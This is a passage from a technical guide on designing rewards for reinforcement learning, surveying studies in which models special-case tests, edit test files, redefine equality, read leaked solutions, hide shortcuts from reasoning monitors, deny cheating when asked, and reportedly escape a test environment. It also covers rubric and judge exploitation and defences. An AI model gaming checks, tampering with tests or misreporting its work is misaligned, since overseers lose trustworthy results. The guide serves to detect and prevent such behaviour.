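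In a comparable run that kept the reasoning hidden from the reward, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This supports Google's explanation that direct pressure on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning them. It is also reassuring about checks that score only the answer. The update gives every token of a response the same advantage, so penalizing a list also makes the reasoning before it less likely, but this indirect pressure had little visible effect on what the model disclosed in that run.

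A penalty that isn't aimed at shortcuts can also change a model's reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments in which openly available models learned to cheat on their tasks. When training included a penalty for drifting from the original model, the models cheated while their reasoning described solving the problem. A designer who relies on reading the reasoning should therefore compare it with the answers, because a model can admit to fewer shortcuts without taking fewer.

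### An order of work

These results suggest the following procedure for a new reward:

1. Write each degenerate answer from the earlier table for the new task and run it through the verifier. Add correct answers in several forms to find false rejections. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) automates this kind of search by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs to expose its faults. The faults it looks for include verifiers that run only the visible tests or accept printed output as proof that code works.
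2. Have the untrained model answer each task about 16 times, and score the answers with both the planned reward and a stricter check. Zhang found that such an audit predicted well which programming tasks would reward wrong code during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repair or remove the worst tasks.
3. Put the reliable checks into a gate, in order of cost. Use the size of an answer as an upper limit, and set the limit from the longest rule that the tasks require.
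4. Keep at least one stricter check out of the reward. If the gate includes renaming, this could be a set of fresh trains.
5. Select tasks by how often the model passes the gate, so that most groups contain at least one correct rule.
6. If different answers can earn partial rewards, check how the training software scales them. Work through a group with no correct rule by hand.
7. Leave the reasoning out of the reward, apart from any limit on its length.
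8. Run a short training test with several random seeds, and apply the stricter check to a sample of answers at regular intervals.
9. If the model finds a new way around the gate, add that answer to the collection from step 1, repair the verifier and restart from a model saved before the problem appeared.

Restarting matters because the faulty run has already changed the model, and models trained on its answers can learn to hack the reward too. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first learned from recorded solutions, only 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Solutions from a faulty run therefore need a stricter check before anyone reuses them as training data.

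During training, the following quantities show different problems:

| Quantity | What a change can indicate |
|---|---|
| Pass rate on the rewarded check minus pass rate on the stricter one | A rise indicates accepted errors |
| Pass rate on the stricter check | A fall or a plateau means the model isn't finding more rules |
| Share of groups in which no answer passes | A high share means wasted computation |
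| Share of rejected answers that are correct | A rise means the checks are too narrow for the model's answers |
| Share of "no rule found" answers, by difficulty | A rise on easy tasks means the model gives up too soon |
| Size of the final answer, separate from the reasoning | Growth can indicate disguised lists |

The gap in the top row is the most important, and a designer can't get it from the training record. In Helff and colleagues' run with the extensional reward, the gap widened while the reward kept rising. A designer should read it together with the row below, because a gap of zero can also mean that every answer fails. If 2% of accepted answers are errors, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

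A gap can also come from faults in the stricter check. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned the reward in the main model's runs but failed the larger set of tests. Only about 48% were definitely wrong, so someone has to read a sample of the disputed answers before changing the reward. The stricter check also becomes less useful each time the designer uses it to choose between versions of the reward, because the chosen version may be the one whose errors the check misses. A final test on new trains, drawn after the last change to the reward, avoids this problem.

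## Software tasks, where tests are the examples

A test suite is a finite set of examples. Each test runs a program on an input and compares the output with what the test's author expects, so running the suite is an extensional check. The hypothesis is a program or a patch to an existing one. People usually write tests to catch mistakes made by programmers who are trying to write correct code, so the tests can miss faults that no competent programmer would introduce.

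### Patches that passed their tests

Researchers in automated program repair met this problem years before language models wrote much code. GenProg, one of the best-known repair systems, starts with a program that fails at least one test. It changes the code at random, favours the versions that pass the most tests, changes those again, and stops when a version passes every test. In 2012 its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each.

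In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it also removed the defect.

| System | Bugs reported fixed | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch | Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion |
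|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |

Most of GenProg's reported fixes failed even on the inputs in the test suite. Some of the test scripts ignored the program's output and checked only whether it ended with exit code 0, which conventionally means success, so a program could pass by stopping early with that code.

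Nearly all the plausible patches had the same effect as deleting code or adding an early return or exit. Deleting a safety check resembles dropping a condition from a rule, because the program then accepts more inputs. If no test contains an input that the program should refuse, the suite can't detect the change. Some patches removed useful features, and others introduced security vulnerabilities. To show how little the elaborate searches had added, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, which matched or beat all three systems.

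They then added tests that exposed the wrong patches and reran GenProg on the same bugs, and it produced no patches. One likely reason is that the language of possible patches was too narrow. Another system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and only 3 of those patches were in GenProg's space. The score also gave the search little direction, since most of the faulty programs already passed every test but one.

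Smith, Barr and colleagues measured overfitting with held-out tests in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015). They had GenProg and a similar tool repair small programs written by students, using one test suite, and then ran a second, independent suite on the repaired programs. The repairs were unlikely to increase the share of independent tests a program passed. When a program already passed most tests, the tools were as likely to break a test as to fix one. Patches were better when the tests used for the repair covered more of the program. Inexperienced programmers also overfitted.

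### Tests that contradict the task

A language model can pass a test by special-casing it, which means writing code that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer. It is hard to count how often models do this, because an honest program passes the same tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, solved the problem by making the tests wrong. They took programming problems from LiveCodeBench and bugs in real projects from SWE-bench, and had a language model alter the tests in one of two ways:

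- A one-off change gives one test a false expected output. If the function should return 4 for the input 2, the test now demands 5.
- A conflicting change keeps the correct test and adds a copy that demands a different output for the same input.

The researchers prompted the models to follow the written description when it disagreed with the tests, and not to edit the tests. Any program that passed had therefore violated these instructions. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers also discarded any altered tests that the original fix or an empty patch could pass.

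GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly used special-casing. Special-casing resembles the general rule with an exception in the train task, but here the exception fits a false label.

A program can't pass conflicting tests by adding an ordinary exception, because a function that depends only on its input can't return both 4 and 5 for the input 2. To pass, it has to use other information or interfere with the comparison. Some models wrote code that counted how often the tests had called the function, and some redefined equality so that every comparison came out true. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder.

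The wording of the prompt and the option to stop made a large difference for some models:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter prompt | Conflicting SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
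| Option to stop and ask for a person | Conflicting SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain the error if a test contradicted the description. This option to stop serves the same purpose as accepting "no rule found" in the train task. It reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1, and it slightly lowered performance on the unaltered tasks. Letting models resubmit after a failed test raised their average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised their cheating rate on tasks with conflicting tests from 33% to 38%.

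### Leaked solutions and newer models

A second way to count cheating is to plant an opportunity and record which agents take it. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, added a folder named "admin" to each of 89 tasks that an agent performs through a computer's command line. The folder held the reference solution and the tests, and software logged every access to them. The researchers ran five agents on all the tasks, both without a warning and with each of four increasingly specific warnings.

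| Agent's model | No warning | "May include hacking vulnerability" | "May contain an information leak" | No solution or test files | No reading of "admin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

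Roth and colleagues consider the second column of rates the most realistic, because a designer can ask an agent not to cheat but doesn't know every weakness to warn it about. The rates without a warning are harder to interpret, because the folder's description said what the files were for but didn't forbid reading them. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the reference solution, and offered to redo the task without it. The total amount of cheating could also be higher than the logged rates, because the log misses any cheating that doesn't involve the folder.

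Agents opened the files more often on harder tasks, which resembles the pattern for enumerations. But half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of a run, so agents often did not wait for their own attempts to fail.

A model's cheating rate depends heavily on which opportunity to cheat the test offers, so a single rate means little without the test it came from. Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models, all except Gemini, on tasks from *ImpossibleBench* and EvilGenie. The four cheated on 78% to 100% of the *ImpossibleBench* tasks and on at most 2% of the EvilGenie tasks. Of the four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least on *ImpossibleBench*.

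The lowest recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. It counts cases where an agent tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. For example, one agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

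The table adds figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report on the same results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
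| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven of twenty places. Since the scenarios cover much more than test suites, these rates don't measure how often the models special-case a test.

Some of the improvement may also depend on whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark called HoneyBench, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. In one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, adding a line that called the environment a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and tested the line in a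 single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Low rates of cheating in finished models offer a reward designer only limited reassurance, because training on a weak check can reinforce even a rare cheat until it is common. Helff and colleagues saw this happen with enumerations when they trained with the extensional reward.

### A date parser with three tests

Suppose a model has to write a function that turns a date such as "5 March 2024" into the form "2024-03-05", and stops with an error if the date doesn't exist. The three visible tests use 5 March 2024, 17 July 1998 and 29 February 2000. The following program stores the answers:

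```
def parse_date(text):
    answers = {"5 March 2024": "2024-03-05",
               "17 July 1998": "1998-07-17",
               "29 February 2000": "2000-02-29"}
    return answers[text]
```

A correct program can use Python's own date functions, which read a day, a month name and a year, and refuse dates that don't exist:

```
from datetime import datetime

def parse_date(text):
    return datetime.strptime(text, "%d %B %Y").date().isoformat()
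```

Both pass all three tests, as do two other wrong programs. One stores the three combinations of day and month but reads the year from the input, so it handles 5 March in any year. The other splits the text into its parts and rearranges them without checking whether the date exists.

### Hidden tests

A hidden test is one that the model can't see while it works. A hidden test with the date 1 May 2011 is enough to catch both programs with stored answers. A program that covered only the three months in the visible tests would get about a quarter of random dates right, so it would have less than a 2% chance of passing three hidden tests with random dates. The program without the existence check passes on every real date, so catching it requires a negative example, such as 31 February 2023, for which the function should stop with an error.

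The main difficulty is getting the expected output for each test, which has to come from a person or a trusted program. Hiding tests can also withhold information that an honest programmer would use. When Zhong and colleagues hid all the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original SWE-bench tasks. Showing some tests and hiding others can limit this loss. The drop in cheating is also limited evidence for hiding tests, because models that couldn't see the altered tests had no way to guess the false outputs they required.

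*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating in programming tasks: hidden tests, a language model that judges the work, and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little. But the study's aim was to identify cheating, which a failed hidden test doesn't prove. That limitation hardly matters when hidden tests determine a reward, because neither an honest mistake nor a stored answer should earn it.

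### Generated and property-based tests

A program can generate many test inputs, but testing also requires a way to judge the outputs. A reference solution, if one exists, can supply the expected outputs. Property-based testing, which the tool QuickCheck popularized after 2000, instead checks a statement that should hold for every input.

For dates, a good property comes from working backwards. The tester picks a random date, writes it out in words, and checks that the function recovers it:

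```
def check(year, month, day):
    text = f"{day} {MONTHS[month]} {year}"
    return parse_date(text) == f"{year}-{month:02}-{day:02}"
```

Here MONTHS[3] is "March", and ":02" writes a number with two digits. The check can produce thousands of labelled dates without anyone working out an answer by hand. Both programs with stored answers fail it almost at once. The program that doesn't test whether a date exists still passes, because the check generates only real dates.

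A weak property is much less useful. If the tester checks only that the output looks like a date, a function that returns "2024-03-05" for every input passes. This is another overgeneral rule, and it passes because the test checks too little, as did the scripts that looked only at GenProg's exit code.

Checking a property usually takes little computation, so most of the effort goes into finding one that is true and strong enough. Many tasks have no convenient inverse like the one for dates. Zhang's experiment is still the best evidence on generated tests in RLVR. Its larger test sets barely changed the main model's final accuracy, and many of their rejections were disputable.

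### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed the method in 1998. Renaming the trains is a special case in which each train should keep its label under its new name. Other metamorphic tests work where renaming doesn't. For example, if a program adds numbers, raising one of them by 1 should raise the total by 1.

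For the date parser, moving an input to the next year should change only the year in the output. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Take a visible test, such as "5 March 2024", and record the function's output.
2. Change the input to "5 March 2025".
3. Check that the new output has 2025 in place of 2024 and is otherwise the same.

The program that stores three full dates fails because it has no entry for the new date. The program that stores only days and months passes, but a different change, such as moving to the next day, would expose it. Each relation tests only the part of the program that its change affects.

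A carelessly chosen relation also rejects correct programs. The third visible test becomes 29 February 2001, which doesn't exist, so the correct program stops with an error. The tester has to exclude that case or expect the error.

Metamorphic tests need no new expected outputs, only another run of the program on each changed input, so they can check programs whose right answers nobody knows. For example, if every road runs in both directions, the shortest route from A to B must be as long as the shortest route from B to A, whatever that length is. But a planner that always returns a length of zero also passes this test, so route planners need ordinary tests as well.

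The best evidence that such a test can work as a reward comes from two training runs by Helff and colleagues, in which the isomorphic check kept the gap near zero. Helff and colleagues used only train puzzles and leave open whether the result holds for other kinds of reasoning. Ordinary software is even further from their setting, because each function needs its own relations.

### Searching for copied values

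A static check examines a program's text without running it. The simplest one for this purpose searches the text for values from the tests, which takes almost no computation. It finds all six stored strings in the first wrong program and none in the correct one.

The check misses the program that stores days and months, because that program contains "5 March" and "03-05" but no complete input or output. If the check also searched for fragments, it would reject any correct program with its own list of month names, since "March" is part of a test. It can't detect that a program lacks a safety check. It is most useful for choosing which programs a person should read, because a false alarm then takes a few minutes of their time and doesn't reduce any reward.

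A language model used as a monitor can read the code more flexibly. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, such monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the altered LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where the changes were more complex. If the monitor is the only defence, training would still reward much of the cheating on tasks like these.

### Patch size

As with the trains, a program that stores answers is longer than one that uses a rule only when there are enough examples. Here three tests are just enough, since the program that stores three dates has five lines and the correct one has three.

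A preference for small patches can favour the wrong one. Suppose a project's date parser checks whether a date exists but treats every year divisible by 100 as a common year. It passes the tests for 2024 and 1998 but fails the third because it rejects 29 February 2000. The proper repair adds an exception for years divisible by 400. Deleting the check makes the program shorter and passes all three tests, but the parser then turns "31 February 2023" into "2023-02-31".

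GenProg's patches had this form. Its developers had asked why it found simple patches for bugs that people fixed with complex ones. Qi and colleagues answered that the simple patches were wrong, and that the human ones were complex because the repairs required it. An earlier study had found GenProg's patches easier to maintain than human ones, which is less surprising if most of them only removed code. A designer can exclude long lists by limiting patch size, but a bonus for each line saved also rewards deletion.

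The table shows the results for the four date programs. Its hidden tests are ordinary dates and one date that doesn't exist, and the search is for complete test strings.

| Program | Visible tests | Hidden real dates | Hidden impossible date | Random dates recovered | Next year | Copied strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python's date functions | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
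| Three stored dates | passes | fails | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Three stored days and months | passes | fails | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| No existence check | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes | passes |

The programs with stored answers pass the impossible-date test because they stop with an error on any input they have not stored. Tests on random dates and a few impossible ones would catch all three wrong programs.

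### Agents that can change the checker

The comparison with ILP no longer holds when a program can affect its own test. An ILP hypothesis cannot change a negative example into a positive one or alter the meaning of entailment, but a coding agent may be able to edit the test files, replace the function that compares outputs, or read the answers from disk. Better examples don't help if the agent can rewrite them, so the testing system must also be isolated from the agent.

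For the date parser, a designer could meet it as follows:

1. Keep the hidden tests and the reference solution off the machine where the agent works.
2. When the agent finishes, copy only the files it was supposed to change into a clean environment with the original tests.
3. Run the function in one process and compare its output in another. Pass only plain text between them, so that the program can't supply an object with its own definition of equality.
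4. Require the expected output as well as a normal exit.
5. Block network access that the task doesn't need.

These measures don't stop special-casing. Zhong and colleagues restored the original tests before scoring, which worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, a model that had mainly edited tests. Other models could still store answers or redefine comparisons. Restoring the tests, unlike hiding them, preserved the models' performance on ordinary tasks.

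Telling a model not to read files is a weak substitute for isolating them. In one of Roth and colleagues' runs, GLM-5.2 was told not to read the contents of the "admin" folder, and it considered whether it could run the files without reading them. Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is also unreliable. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026).

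Many existing tasks lack adequate protection. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks in which three models were told to pass without solving the task. They succeeded on 409 tasks (22%) without seeing the verifier's code. This figure measures how many tasks an agent could cheat on, not how often it would do so unprompted. Agents can run such an audit before training starts. Wang, Li and colleagues built a system for this purpose in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), along with a checklist based on eight recurring benchmark flaws. They argue that designers should make benchmarks secure from the start.

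The boundary has to cover network access as well as the test files. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

Agents that work in teams can also pick up cheats from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of those that then saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Labelling the cheat as rejected helped, but most agents still copied it. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted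 cheat, compared with 32% among those that had seen an empty record. A verifier that rejects a cheat should therefore also keep it out of the record that other agents read.

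## Tasks graded by rubrics and judges

Designers can test a date parser by running it on new dates and checking the output against a calendar, but a reply to a worried parent has no such test, so someone has to read it and decide how good it is. A training run needs more than 100,000 of these decisions, so designers replace the reader with a program that checks part of the answer or a language model that acts as a judge.

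### What the ILP defences need

The defences against degenerate hypotheses depend on five conditions, all of which hold for the train task:

- The answer runs on new cases. The red-car rule classifies train20, but advice about one baby's fever doesn't apply to another patient.
- Correct labels for new cases take little work. A program that knows the rule can label any number of trains.
- The answer is in a fixed language in which length measures complexity. In English, extra words may be padding or necessary detail.
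- The designer knows a change to the task that leaves a good answer valid, such as renaming the trains.
- The correct rule is short. Nobody has a short rule that separates good essays from bad ones.

| Condition | Instructions with checkable constraints | Essays or advice scored by a rubric | Research reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer runs on new cases | no | no | no, though later data can test some claims |
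| Labels take little work | for the constraint only | no, they need an expert | for some citations only |
| Length measures complexity | no | no | no |
| Known harmless change | rewording, unless the constraint concerns wording | rewording | rewording |
| Short true rule | for the constraint only | no | no |

A rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, makes up for part of this. Each criterion works like a labelled example that the answer gets right or wrong, so a designer can keep some criteria out of the reward and use them as fresh cases.

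### Meeting the constraint and ignoring the request

The benchmark IFBench adds a constraint to an ordinary request, such as requiring the answer to contain exactly five numbers. A program checks only the constraint. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro. Three judge models gave its explanation 9.33 out of 10 for quality when the request had no constraint. With the constraint, it answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but scored 2.00. The same five numbers would pass for any request with this constraint, much as the hypothesis "every train is eastbound" covers any train.

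Among the frontier models that Yoon and colleagues tested, those that met more constraints tended to give worse answers. The models answered the same requests well without constraints, so lack of ability doesn't explain this. In all three pairs of Olmo 3 models tested, the version trained with RLVR met more constraints than its predecessor but gave worse answers.

They diagnose the problem with Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer, given the request and the constraint, is

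P(constraint | answer, request) × P(answer | request) / P(constraint | request).

The last term is the same for every answer, so only the first two matter. The verifier measures the first, which is whether the answer meets the constraint. The reward doesn't measure the second, which is how plausible the answer is as a reply to the request alone. The five bare numbers fully meet the constraint but are a very implausible reply to the request.

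Simply adding a bonus for plausibility created a new degenerate answer. A model finds repeated phrases very predictable, so a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to repeat itself. Its answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The researchers' method, CALIF, therefore rewards plausibility only within limits:

1. Before training, the original model answers each request once with the constraint and once without it.
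2. The method computes the average log-probability per token of both answers, given the request alone. The first sets a lower limit and the second an upper limit.
3. During training, an answer below the lower limit gets only the verifier's reward, which is the share of constraints it meets.
4. An answer between the limits gets a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint.
5. An answer above the upper limit gets 0.

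If the limits are −1.8 and −1.2, five bare numbers at −6 get 1, an explanation containing five numbers at −1.5 gets 1.1, and a repeated phrase at −0.7 gets 0. The table gives averages for five setups, with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Constraint score | Answer quality, 1–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 27.0 | 4.51 |
| Verifier reward alone | 44.9 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6 | 4.59 |

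CALIF kept about 43% of the gain in the constraint score and avoided the loss of quality. Strengthening the usual penalty for drifting from the original model was less effective. In the smallest model, a penalty strong enough to preserve quality raised the constraint score from 22.2 to only 23.0, while CALIF raised it to 28.8.

The bare numbers still earn 1 out of a possible 1.1, so the correction works mainly by comparison within a group. If all eight answers meet the constraint and only one is a real explanation, dividing by the standard deviation gives that one an advantage of +2.6 and the others −0.4. But if the group has four failed answers, three bare numbers and one real explanation, the bare numbers still get about +0.95. This may be why quality fell by 0.28 points on prompts where the model newly learned to meet the constraint. The verifier reward alone lowered it by 2.05 points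 on such prompts. The limits also come from the original model's answers, so CALIF can preserve that model's quality but isn't designed to raise it much.

### Rubrics that pay for mentioning things

For essays and advice, a judge model usually marks each criterion of a rubric as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) describes a case analogous to a hypothesis that just lists the trains. A model had to write scientific abstracts that matched eight details, such as the research area and the sample size. It instead wrote a single sentence that mentioned all eight, and scored 8 out of 8 because the judge checked each detail separately.

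Most rubric criteria check whether an answer contains something. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified 12,956 criteria in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* and found that those requiring content, disclaimers or formatting carried 90.2% of the weight, while those penalizing errors or unwanted material carried 8.6%. Such a rubric resembles a data set with hardly any negative examples, so an answer that mentions everything meets nearly all the criteria.

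Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. With the weak judge, a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% later. With the strong judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge typically gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement or only implied a claim.

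Using a better judge didn't fix the flaws in the rubric. On medical questions, panel members using the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

If a reward adds up the scores on each criterion, an answer can make up for missing the most important advice by collecting easier points. With ten equal criteria, an answer that leaves out "call an ambulance" loses 0.1, but reminders to rest and to drink fluids earn 0.1 each. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions. It measured coverage, which is the score on each question's detailed rubric, and appropriateness, which is the score on physician-written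 criteria kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a failure condition | 35.0 | 36.8 |
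| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the model trained on the sum replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria. Each group of criteria is a small gate, and its failure condition removes the group's credit if the response has a specified fault, such as delaying urgent care.

Every reward in the table left appropriateness well below the untrained model's. The grouped rewards are added across groups, so extra material still increases the reward. Training the model to imitate a set of sample answers, without any rubric reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3. A language model judged both measures, so these figures don't show how patients would fare.

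### Judges that accept empty or flattering answers

A judge can also accept an answer that has no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a training run collapsed. The model's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, often just a generic opening to a solution, and the judge kept accepting them. They then gave ten nearly empty answers to several judges that had the correct answer for comparison. On one set of questions, Llama 3 70B accepted these answers 66% of the time on average, GPT-4o 10% and Claude 4 0.7%. The better judges of 2025 rarely accepted them on that set, but accepted them more often on some others.

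Real judges have several biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model has exploited. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore plants one known bias at a time. The reward was a judge's ordinary score plus 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing, a set format or self-praise. In six of eight runs, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478. Exploitation started earlier when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, probably because training reinforced the two together. On health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

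The degenerate answers of this setting have close relatives in the train task:

| Answer | Check that accepts it | Relative in the train task |
|---|---|---|
| Five numbers and no explanation | A program that counts numbers | Every train is eastbound |
| One sentence that mentions every required detail | Separate criteria | List of the eastbound trains |
| Long advice with the key decision buried | A sum of criteria for content | An overgeneral rule scored on positives alone |
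| A generic opening line | A judge with the correct answer | Every train is eastbound |
| Praise for its own quality | A judge with a bias | Number in the name is below ten |

### Weaker versions of the ILP checks

Rewording an answer before the judge sees it is the nearest equivalent of renaming. If the judge compares two answers, the designer can show them in both orders and count a win only when the judge picks the same answer twice. These tests detect rewards for wording or position. Rewording would remove a bonus for particular words, but a faithful paraphrase would keep any self-praise in the answer. Stability under rewording is also weak evidence that a reward is sound. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a paraphrase changed the weighted-sum reward by only about one point, yet training against that reward halved appropriateness.

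Changes that should make an answer worse are more informative. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the weighted-sum reward by 0.9 points, a change no larger than a harmless paraphrase caused. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. A designer who tried these two edits would have seen the fault without training a model. For instruction following, a similar test could pair an answer with a different request and check that the judge rejects the mismatched pair.

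Such contrast cases can also be used to train the judge, as negative examples. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these openings as wrong. They added them to 160,000 existing examples and trained two judges on the combined set. Both judges accepted almost none of the empty answers, and the smaller one still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers. The added examples all stop too early, so they don't teach a judge to notice an answer that goes on too long.

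Length control is a poor substitute for compression. In the medical experiment, answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate, because the sum still rewarded the wrong material. A length limit also pushes in the wrong direction for the one-sentence abstract and the five bare numbers, which are already too short.

Varying the criteria is closer to drawing fresh cases. Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They graded all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stayed comparable. They trained against a cheap judge and measured progress with a stronger one that cost about 20 times as much. The figures below are the stronger judge's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model on questions from outside the training data, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

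| Criteria removed at each step | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Removing criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On the science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria. The criteria still come from a fixed list, so an answer that mentions every item on the list does well under any selection. Near-duplicates weaken the method further. If two criteria cover nearly the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Removing similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and it improved the results for both subjects at every model size.

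Rubrics also have a version of the counterexample loop. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricArmor*, use one as follows:

1. A model writes a rubric for a request.
2. An attacking model writes a bad answer that should meet every criterion. For "What is the capital of France?", the answer might name Paris but place it in Asia.
3. The usual judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and another model confirms that it has a serious fault.
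4. A repair model revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria remain.
5. The loop ends after seven rounds, or earlier if several attempts in a row produce no accepted revision.

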